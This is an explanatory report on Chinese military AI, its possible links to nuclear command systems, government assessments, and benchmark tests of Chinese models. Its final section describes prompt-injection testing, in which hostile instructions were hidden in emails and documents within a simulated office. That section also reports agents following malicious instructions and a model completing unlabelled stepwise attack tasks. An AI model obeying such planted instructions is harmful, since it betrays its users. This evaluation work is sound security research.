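# Monitoring China's Civil and Military AI and Its Links to Nuclear Systems

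## China's AI programmes, its nuclear forces and the people who watch them

China is one of nine states with nuclear weapons, and its companies and laboratories build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is enlarging its nuclear arsenal and adopting AI at the same time. Governments and independent analysts abroad try to follow both efforts. They also ask whether AI helps run China's nuclear weapons and whether American military AI could help the United States find and destroy them.

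The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The PLA's Rocket Force operates the land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. In April 2024 the leadership broke up the Strategic Support Force and placed its parts directly under the commission. According to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which the US Department of War wrote for Congress, an Aerospace Force now operates most satellites and supports missile warning, a Cyberspace Force handles cyber and electronic warfare, and an Information Support Force runs the networks. Any AI in Chinese nuclear command would probably belong to one of these three forces or to the Rocket Force.

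### Who builds AI in China

Commercial companies build the best-known Chinese models. DeepSeek, whose parent company is the investment firm High-Flyer, trains large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Huawei, a telecommunications manufacturer, designs AI chips. Such firms sell mostly to civilians, but the Pentagon says the PLA could use a good language model to write code for cyber operations, answer staff officers' questions and tailor propaganda to its audience. None of these tasks requires a model developed by the military. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) mentions robot dogs that run on DeepSeek.

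State-owned groups make most of China's weapons and military electronics. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars and communications equipment, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) makes rockets and satellites, and China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO) makes arms for ground troops. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reviewed two years of PLA contract awards and found these three ahead of all other state-owned suppliers of AI. The three groups have close ties to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities long linked to the arms industry, and to the many institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Among the suppliers, CSET also found many private firms, most of them founded after 2010, and some universities with no well-documented defence links.

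The PLA also does its own research. Its Academy of Military Sciences works on doctrine and technology, its National University of Defense Technology trains military engineers and builds supercomputers, and its hospitals study devices that connect brains to computers. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, a civilian body, designs China's nuclear warheads, and according to the Pentagon it also made advances in 2024 on a laser component for a new type of computer chip.

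### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. The policy aims to address a weakness in the defence sector, which state-owned companies dominate. The Department of War says these companies face little competition and so have little reason to cut costs or work efficiently. Much of the country's AI talent also works elsewhere. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 made himself head of the commission that carries it out.

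Chinese leaders before Xi promoted "civil-military integration", and in *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program*, a 2023 interview in The China Project, the analyst Elsa Kania lists the belief that Xi invented military-civil fusion as the first of four myths. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* notes that the two Chinese phrases have often been given the same English translation, although "fusion" is the literal translation of the newer one and closer to its full meaning. Fusion covers logistics, recruitment and wartime mobilization planning as well as weapons research. The Pentagon reports that a broader slogan, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", has since absorbed fusion, so analysts who search recent Chinese documents only for the old phrase will miss part of the current policy.

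The PLA can learn of private advances in AI and pay for military versions through fairly ordinary channels: conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.

Sources disagree about how well military-civil fusion works. The US State Department fact sheet *The Chinese Communist Party's Military-Civil Fusion Policy* presents it as a party strategy for acquiring the world's research and intellectual property for the PLA. CSET found private firms active in military AI but could not tell whether the policy had brought them there. Many of these firms advertise to both civilian and military buyers, which suggests an ordinary commercial motive. The disagreement affects what analysts need to monitor. If fusion were complete, every gain in Chinese civilian AI would also be a military gain, and measuring the civilian sector would be enough. If it is patchy,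 analysts need evidence for each transfer. CSET's contract records better fit a patchy fusion, since established defence suppliers still lead the field.

### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese military writers describe modernization as a sequence of three stages. Mechanization gives a military engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through sensors and digital networks. Intelligentization builds AI into weapons, command posts, targeting and logistics. The PLA calls war between forces of this last kind "intelligentized warfare".

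For example, a mechanized artillery battery drives its guns to the firing position. An informatized one receives the target's coordinates from a drone over a data link. In an intelligentized one, software identifies the target in the drone's video, selects a gun, and either requests an officer's approval to fire or fires without it.

The PLA no longer treats mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as strictly sequential. Its goal for 2027 calls for all three to advance together, which Yuan reads as a decision to pursue informatization and intelligentization in parallel so as not to miss a worldwide shift. China aims to have basically completed military modernization by 2035 and to have "world-class forces" by 2049. Chinese analysts often speak of "overtaking on the curve", as a driver who cannot pass on the straight might do at a bend, and they hope AI will provide such an opening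 in the contest with the United States.

Under the PLA's core operational concept, which the Pentagon translates as multi-domain precision warfare, a network of sensors and command systems would gather data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. AI would process the data quickly, and commanders would use the result to find and strike weak points in the American force. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers and found the same emphasis on the "kill chain", the series of steps from detecting a target to hitting it. They also found PLA decision-makers beginning to admit that integrating AI will be hard and may create new vulnerabilities. The theory and doctrine are unfinished, so "intelligentized" in a Chinese text more often describes a goal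 than a weapon in service.

### Who decides, and what carries the order

Writers on nuclear weapons often run two things together. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes them apart. Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and his definitions come from American doctrine. Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority. It has five functions:

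- managing the force, which covers assigning, training and maintaining it
- planning for its use
- monitoring events and possible targets
- deciding whether to use the weapons
- directing the force to carry out the decision, or to stop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, buildings, procedures and people through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. A leader's decision to retaliate is an act of command and control, while NC3 includes the satellite that saw the attack, the cable that carried the alarm and the officer who checks that the order is genuine. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

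China publishes no comparable account. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, observes that official Chinese documents offer guiding principles more than operational detail, and that most of what outsiders know about Chinese NC3 comes from secondary sources. The main one is a March 2024 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank. According to the study, the Central Military Commission holds nuclear authority and would most likely send a launch order directly to the missile units, bypassing the joint commands that direct conventional operations. The Washington Times (2024) reported the study's conclusion that Xi holds the ultimate authority to launch. Saalman relies on the same study, so the newspaper's report is not independent confirmation of her account.

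If the commission has sole authority and its chairman has ultimate authority, it is unclear whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need other members' consent. Corruption investigations into at least three members since 2023 make the answer harder to guess.

China developed its nuclear command and control system around land-based missiles. Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* traces how mobile launchers, digital networks, partial automation, early warning and the prospect of nuclear patrols by submarine have since changed it. She frames the choices designers face as a balance between negative control, which prevents any launch the leadership has not ordered, and positive control, which ensures that an ordered launch happens. Storing warheads in a locked depot far from their missiles gives excellent negative control but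 slows a launch, so a force that must fire within minutes has to give up some of that control.

### One warning, from satellite to silo

If the United States launched an intercontinental ballistic missile at China from a silo in the Midwest, the missile's engine would burn for a few minutes and give off intense heat. Chinese satellites in geosynchronous orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, probably carry infrared sensors designed to pick up this heat. According to the Department of War, the satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

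The flight takes roughly half an hour, so about 26 minutes remain. China also has several large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can detect a ballistic missile thousands of kilometres away. They can probably corroborate the satellite's alert and add data on the missile, but only once it comes into view. A warhead covers about seven kilometres a second, so if a radar first detects it 4,000 kilometres away, a little under ten minutes remain. In that time officers must assess the data, reach the leadership, receive a decision and pass it to the launch crews, who must then check the order and carry it out. Solid-fuel missiles can leave their silos almost at once. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that it can launch this way. An attack from a submarine closer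 to China would leave less time for every step.

The Pentagon calls firing back after detecting an attack, but before the warheads land, an early warning counterstrike. The more familiar American term, launch on warning, means much the same thing. The Pentagon judges that China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it through the decade, but does not conclude that China already has it.

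Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must both confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real. For instance, sunlight glinting off high cloud may look like a rocket flame to an infrared satellite, but a radar looking for the same missile would detect nothing. China has both kinds of sensor, but nobody outside the country knows whether its procedures require both to agree. If Chinese leaders relied on the satellite alone, they would have most of half an hour to act, but waiting for stronger evidence from radar would leave them perhaps ten minutes.

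All this is hard to reconcile with no first use, China's declared policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons. Under that policy, if American conventional missiles wrecked a Chinese naval base, China could respond with conventional missiles but not nuclear ones. Saalman notes that two Chinese white papers, issued in May and November 2025, restate the pledge. An early warning counterstrike is consistent with it if the warning is true, because the other side has already launched, but if the warning is false, China would break the pledge while its leaders believed they were keeping it. The Pentagon thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter conventional intervention as well, especially over Taiwan, which makes it less clear what the pledge would mean in a war.

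AI could be used at almost any point in this chain, from sorting the satellite's data to summarizing the options for the leader. Shanahan worries most about the minutes when nobody has time to ask how a machine reached its assessment.

### Survivability and entanglement

A country adopts early warning counterstrike, despite its risks, because it fears losing its weapons on the ground. Survivability means that enough nuclear weapons would survive a first strike for the country to retaliate. The share that survives can be small. If an attacker destroys 95 of 100 missiles and each of the remaining five can destroy a city, the attack still makes no sense.

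Truck-mounted missiles and submerged submarines survive because the enemy does not know where they are, and Shanahan counts them as the most survivable forces. Silos cannot move and are visible in satellite images, so they depend on concrete, large numbers or launching their missiles before the attack arrives. AI matters to the survival of these forces even if China never puts it into its own nuclear systems. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that American AI will analyse surveillance data well enough to find the mobile launchers and submarines. If that happened, China would rely more on its silos and on launching their missiles early.

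Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, satellites or networks, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. The standard example is the DF-26, a missile with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres that can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reason to destroy DF-26 launchers that were firing conventional warheads at its ships, but Chinese leaders could see such a strike as the start of a campaign against their nuclear deterrent. China's large phased-array radars watch for incoming missiles and also track satellites, so an American strike on them to protect satellites from Chinese attack might also disable China's warning of a nuclear attack.

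An AI tool that the PLA adopts for conventional war can therefore influence nuclear decisions without anyone having approved it for that purpose, because both forces use the same network. Shanahan thinks leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information in front of them.

### The watchers

A fairly small group of institutions produces most of the public evidence.

- The Pentagon, which took the name Department of War in 2025, has reported to Congress on Chinese military power every year for a quarter of a century.
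- The US intelligence agencies collect secret evidence and publish a short unclassified threat assessment each year.
- Congress has bodies of its own, among them the commission behind the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), whose mandate is the security effects of trade with China.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, including Chinese ones.
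- CSET reads PLA purchase notices and Chinese technical literature.
- RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the American military, reads PLA journals and officers' statements.
- The Federation of American Scientists counts nuclear weapons in the Nuclear Notebook, a column that dates back to 1987 and in which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*, described a larger and more varied Chinese force than ever before.
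- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, estimates the world's arsenals from open sources and published Saalman's survey.
- Epoch AI, a research group, counts AI chips and tracks how fast models improve.

All of them except SIPRI are American, and the government bodies on the list belong to a state preparing for a possible war with China. This affects what they look for, but it is not a reason to dismiss their findings.

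### What a satellite cannot photograph

These institutions know far more about China's missiles than about its military software because silo construction is visible. Digging a silo takes months of work with heavy machinery in open country, and analysts found China's three large silo fields in commercial satellite images. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026) gives SIPRI's current estimates of around 620 warheads and hundreds of missiles already loaded into those fields. These figures carry error, but they refer to physical objects that analysts can observe again.

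Satellite images can't show whether officers or a program rank the incoming alarms at a command post, and a software update could change the arrangement overnight. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a PLA unit copies one onto its own machines, there is no shipment to detect, and the developer may never find out.

Informed people can therefore contradict each other on basic facts. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3. Yuan wrote in May 2026 that nuclear-armed states were already doing so. The eight months between the two statements may explain some of the difference, but definitions probably explain more, since people disagree about whether a program that filters radar tracks is AI or routine automation. Images of Chinese bases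 could not settle the matter, so analysts have to rely on indirect evidence about the software: the chips it needs, the contracts that pay for it, the articles officers write about it and the behaviour of the models that Chinese companies release publicly.

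## What governments publish about Chinese AI

Official assessments of Chinese AI differ from almost all other public sources because some of the people who write them have seen secret evidence. These writers can use intercepted messages, informants and spy satellites, but they have to remove most traces of them before publication. The United States publishes more of these assessments than any other country, largely because Congress requires them by law.

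### From secret evidence to a public text

In the Annual Threat Assessment, American intelligence agencies describe the dangers they expect over roughly the next year. Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the report. The latest edition uses information available up to 14 March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who serve the Director of National Intelligence, worked on it with all the agencies. The director's office published it on 18 March (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

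Before a text like this is published, reviewers delete or make vague anything that might show an adversary how the United States learned a fact. A sentence about what an informant saw at a particular base may be reduced to one that begins "China probably has". The council offers policymakers more detail in a classified setting. According to The Military Reading Room, a newsletter on military history and strategy, the Pentagon produces its annual China report in classified and public versions and sends it mainly to the congressional committees on armed services and foreign relations.

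The Pentagon wrote that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the same silos in commercial satellite images and has not found enough evidence to confirm this. He suspects that the Pentagon relied on informants or intercepted signals, which the public cannot check.

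### What the Pentagon says about AI

The Pentagon released its 2025 China report on 23 December 2025, according to Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*. The Pentagon report mainly covers 2024 and was still the newest edition in early December 2026. Most of its material on AI is in about six of its 100 pages.

The Department of War writes that Chinese companies and universities made progress on large language models in 2024, including on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It judges that they narrowed the gap with the leading American models, but gives no test scores and does not say how wide the gap was or is. The military uses it lists are mostly possibilities. Its clearest statement about actual use is that, by 2024, cyber operators with links to the Chinese state had used AI to study target networks, deceive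 people into giving them access and refine their commands.

The Pentagon is more specific and more sceptical about unmanned systems. Chinese manufacturers advertise drones that use AI to navigate and coordinate with one another, but the Pentagon found that these generally still need people to program fixed targets in advance, fly the aircraft remotely or supply a lot of other input. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, exhibitors showed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed one. They also showed equipment for launching drones from trucks and drone swarms from aircraft. According to the Pentagon, the AI in these exhibits was either promised for the future or limited to a modest function for a narrow task.

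The main development in intelligence analysis is that China is fielding technology that automatically detects and tracks objects from low-orbit satellites, which would help the PLA find American ships. The Pentagon counts more than 359 Chinese intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites in January 2024. A few pages later it writes that 67 launches during 2024 brought the total to more than 500, although 359 plus 67 is 426. The larger figure refers to satellites "capable" of this work, so it may include civilian satellites that the smaller one leaves out, but the Pentagon does not explain the difference.

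There is less evidence on decision support. The Pentagon lists it among the PLA's AI investments and judges that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames. PLA staffs want these simulations to show commanders the likely results of different plans. The Pentagon does not identify any system that already advises commanders in operations.

The Pentagon's account of China's nuclear forces describes satellites, radars and rapid missile launches without mentioning AI. The Pentagon may have no evidence of AI in those systems, may have evidence it cannot publish, or may not have thought the matter worth including. The omission therefore doesn't show whether China uses AI in nuclear warning or command.

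The Pentagon writes in its executive summary that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, including military AI. The detail in the later pages is less striking and includes drones that need a person to choose their targets. Both can be true, since research may speed up long before working weapons appear, but the later pages are a better guide to what the PLA could use in 2024.

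### Why two editions are hard to compare

Earlier editions of the Pentagon's annual report on China repeated old assessments and added new ones, but the 2025 edition mostly reports what is new. Korda notes that it omits China's ballistic missile submarines and attributes the omission to a lack of new information, not to a change in the Pentagon's view of them. Analysts now have to read several years of reports to get the full assessment.

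The same difficulty affects AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes a passage about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) from the previous edition of the Pentagon's report. Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people with the foreign-language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda. The Pentagon thought generative AI might solve this problem, and named Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei among the companies developing it. In the new edition, the Pentagon notes more briefly that language models can tailor content for influence operations.

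The shorter passage does not show whether AI has made up for the missing linguists, because officials may have had nothing to add. For the same reason, counting references to AI in successive editions would be a poor way to measure Chinese progress. It is reasonable to keep an older finding until something contradicts it, while remembering its date. That works better for submarines than for AI, where a finding from 2023 may describe software that nobody uses any more.

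### A threat assessment with less about the PLA

In March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" of the United States in AI and wrote that it aims to take over global leadership by 2030. They attributed its strength to a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. They noted that AI had influenced targeting in recent wars but did not connect this to China. Their pages on AI and on China do not explain how the PLA uses the technology.

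A year earlier the agencies had been more explicit. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in March 2025 that they judged the PLA probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people online and support network attacks. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three assessments and finds that AI became much more prominent in 2026, while disinformation, a major concern in 2024, almost disappeared. In discussing this drop, the article notes that the Trump administration closed government work against misinformation.

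Other official evidence suggests that the change took place in Washington. Only three months before the 2026 assessment, the Pentagon wrote about Spamouflage, an online influence operation linked to China's Ministry of Public Security. The Pentagon judged that, as of January 2025, the operation had almost certainly spread AI-generated material through fake social media accounts in Europe, Japan and the Philippines. The agencies gave no sign that China had abandoned such methods.

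Two official documents can also appear to disagree when one describes an ability and the other an intention. The Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The intelligence agencies wrote that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. Anyone monitoring military AI has to distinguish in a similar way between a plan to use language models, a working model, and a unit that has trained with it.

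### Congress's own investigators

Congress also pays for assessments that the executive branch does not control. It created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, when it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In *The China Commission's Report*, Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, explains that Congress approved closer trade but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The commission reports facts and recommends laws and policies.

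The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each under a Republican and a Democratic co-chair. It posts the transcripts online, so readers can trace some of its conclusions to a named witness and see what other witnesses thought. The intelligence agencies offer nothing like this. But the commission also hears from foreign officials and receives classified briefings from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the public can't tell how much those private sessions shaped a conclusion.

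The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026. One of its ten chapters covers China's use of data and another covers the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished models. The commission made 30 recommendations and marked ten as priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). 吳's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the commission also found that the PLA still wants American chips because Chinese ones do not meet its needs.

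*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a study by the commission's staff from earlier in the year, argues that Chinese laboratories gain from releasing their models openly and charging little for their best products. Low prices and open weights attract users, whose changes improve the models, and better models attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The number shows wide civilian use but not who the users are. Beijing may be growing more cautious about openness. The commission's staff noted in a bulletin of 10 November 2026, posted on USCC's *Research* page, that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced models.

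A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), produced by a joint congressional investigation, followed on 20 November. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, whereas the Pentagon had described a narrowing gap and credited Chinese companies and universities with the progress. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of what will happen when American companies block Chinese developers' access to their models. The developers may fall behind if they depend heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but blocking access will do less if their own research explains most of the gain.

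The committee's report has an annex on the developer Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. The committee's chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at public expense. They recommend an American alternative to China's open-weight models. Because the chairmen had a policy to promote, there is reason to look for contrary evidence, though the findings may still be true.

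### Assessments from Tokyo, Taipei and London

In its 2025 annual white paper, Japan's defence ministry called China's military activities the greatest strategic challenge Japan has faced. Recent editions treat military AI largely as a matter of Chinese doctrine and cite Beijing's 2019 defence white paper, which said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. This is good evidence of the PLA's aims but reveals little about its current capabilities.

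In its National Defense Report of October 2025, Taiwan's defence ministry warned that China was using AI tools to weaken the island's cybersecurity and look for vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure. Taiwan is the target of much of this activity and can examine attacks on its own networks, so it may know things that Washington does not. It also needs foreign military support, which gives it a reason to publicize the danger.

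Britain's Strategic Defence Review, led by three outside reviewers and published by the government in June 2025, called China a "sophisticated and persistent challenge". The reviewers were especially concerned that British forces would encounter Chinese technology wherever they fought, including technology used by other countries. The American assessments give far more attention to the competition for leadership in AI.

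These governments worry about different things, but their agreement on a fact is not four separate confirmations. Britain and the United States share a great deal of intelligence, and the British forecast of 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 matches the Pentagon's. Taiwan's evidence from its own networks is more independent than a figure an ally may have supplied.

### What "probably" means

American intelligence analysts attach numbers to some ordinary words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis, uses these ranges:

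- "likely" or "probably" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent
- "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent
- "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent

The Pentagon uses the same words in its China report without defining them there. If it follows the directive, statements containing "probably" could be wrong almost half the time. The words also describe the analysts' judgement, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell whether that judgement rests on ten good sources or one doubtful one.

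A conclusion that depends on several uncertain judgements is less likely to be true than any one of them. The Pentagon writes that China's large radars "probably" can confirm a satellite's warning of attack, and that this information "probably" enables a launch before the enemy's warheads land. Suppose the radars have a 70 per cent chance of working as described and, if they do, the information has a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If "probably" can mean anything from 55 to 80 per cent, the chance of both is between about 30 and 64 per cent.

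Other sentences contain no hedging word. Two examples are the statements that Chinese companies narrowed the gap in language models and that drones still need human operators. An unhedged statement doesn't necessarily have better evidence behind it than a hedged one, since officials may have just considered the point uncontroversial.

### Delay and motive

The Pentagon's report was about a year behind events when it appeared. Korda points out that its maps of missile bases dated from April 2024 and that China's military parade of September 2025 came too late to be included. A year's delay matters little for missile silos, which stay in place, but in December 2026 the Pentagon's latest public view of Chinese language models still covered the models of 2024. The intelligence agencies published only four days after their cutoff, but gave much less detail about China's military AI.

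Officials have reasons to exaggerate China's AI capabilities. The Pentagon asks Congress for money to meet the threats it describes. It also had its own AI programme to promote, and a close Chinese rival helps justify spending on it. DefenseScoop noted that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI tools, in the same month as the China report.

Governments also have reasons to soften their language. In the preface to the 2025 report, the Pentagon wrote that relations with China were stronger than they had been in many years and promised more contact between the two militaries. It called the growth of Chinese military power "logical" for a country that was becoming richer. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* contrasts this with the previous edition, in which the Biden administration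 called China a "pacing challenge". The Pentagon is much harsher in the executive summary, where it writes that China's buildup has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable. The tone seems to have changed more in the preface than in the findings.

Critics accuse the agencies of understatement too. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that they played down cyber threats and China's strategy towards Taiwan. The Pentagon has also underestimated China's nuclear growth. In 2020 it expected the stockpile to double within ten years, but by its own count the number of warheads roughly tripled in four.

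Both sides have incentives to slant what they publish, so the most useful findings are often those that go against the publisher's interests. The Pentagon had strong reasons to make Chinese drones sound formidable. Its judgement that their AI was modest or not yet delivered therefore deserves more confidence than a general warning that China's progress is accelerating.

Beijing attacks the motive behind these documents. StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S* reports that Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, responded to the March 2025 threat assessment by accusing the United States of having long "hyped up" the China threat as an excuse to preserve its military hegemony. His point about motive is fair, but he did not identify an error. China could correct any errors by publishing its own evidence, but it keeps its military strategic guidelines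 secret, and the Pentagon writes that it hides important requirements of its 2027 modernization goals. Outsiders can check the claim about language models without help from either government because so many Chinese models are open-weight.

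## Testing Chinese AI models

Outsiders can test an open-weight Chinese model by running it on their own computers and giving it the same tasks as an American model. Other people can repeat the test, whereas they can rarely check the evidence behind an intelligence assessment. The method covers only models that companies choose to release, so it can't be used on anything the PLA has built or altered for itself.

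### The first government tests

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025. Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on DeepSeek, which take actions as well as answer questions, were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

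The announcement was partly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thanked President Trump and declared that "American AI dominates". The politics are no reason to doubt the scores, but the evaluation is a better source for them than the press release.

CAISI also found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese, about as much as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so testing it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

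### One evaluation from start to finish

Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed three weeks later and describes the testing procedure in unusual detail.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese rival, and with American models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected users. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the setup had not weakened the model. The prompt also affected scores on the mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without one that Z.ai recommends.

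In its capability tests, CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services and ran them with their outer safety filters off, so that a refusal to write attack code would not count as an inability to write it.

The tasks ranged from school mathematics to hacking. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark and task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
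|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fix real bugs in public software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
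| GPQA Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: solve competition mathematics for schools | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

Every model scores close to full marks in mathematics, so the test no longer separates them. GLM-5.2's half-point lead over Opus 4.8 in science is smaller than the margin of error. The differences are large on long practical tasks, and largest in hacking and rewriting software.

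CAISI next tested security in a simulated office, where the model worked as an assistant. The testers hid hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it could access. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to it, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the American ones. These results are a marked improvement on those of the DeepSeek models of 2025.

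The last tests measured refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, as a military user probably would. CAISI published no censorship test for GLM-5.2.

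### From a score to a number of months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from the study of human examinations. The theory gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability that the model succeeds at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates both from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and plots ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 200 points stronger has odds of about 3.2 to one, or a 76 per cent chance of success, and a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance.

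The lag is measured from the release of an earlier American model of about the same ability. For GLM-5.2, that was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, so the lag was a little over six months. In hacking, the closest match was Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so the lag was about four months.

Chinese and American models rarely have exactly the same score, and the choice between near matches can change the estimated lag considerably. Suppose a Chinese model released on 1 June scores 148, and American models had scored 146 the previous 1 October and 150 on 1 January. The lag is eight months if the Chinese model is matched to the weaker American model and five if it is matched to the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 148 in mid-November, which gives a lag of six and a half months. scaling01 compares these three definitions in *Have Chinese AI Models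 Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, and prefers a fitted line.

Epoch AI, using its own Epoch Capabilities Index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had lagged the best closed ones by four months, or eight points on the index, since January.

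The eight-point gap and the four-month gap seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The most likely explanation is that progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in months stays small for a while because the older American models that the Chinese model matches were at the frontier until recently. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, were large jumps.

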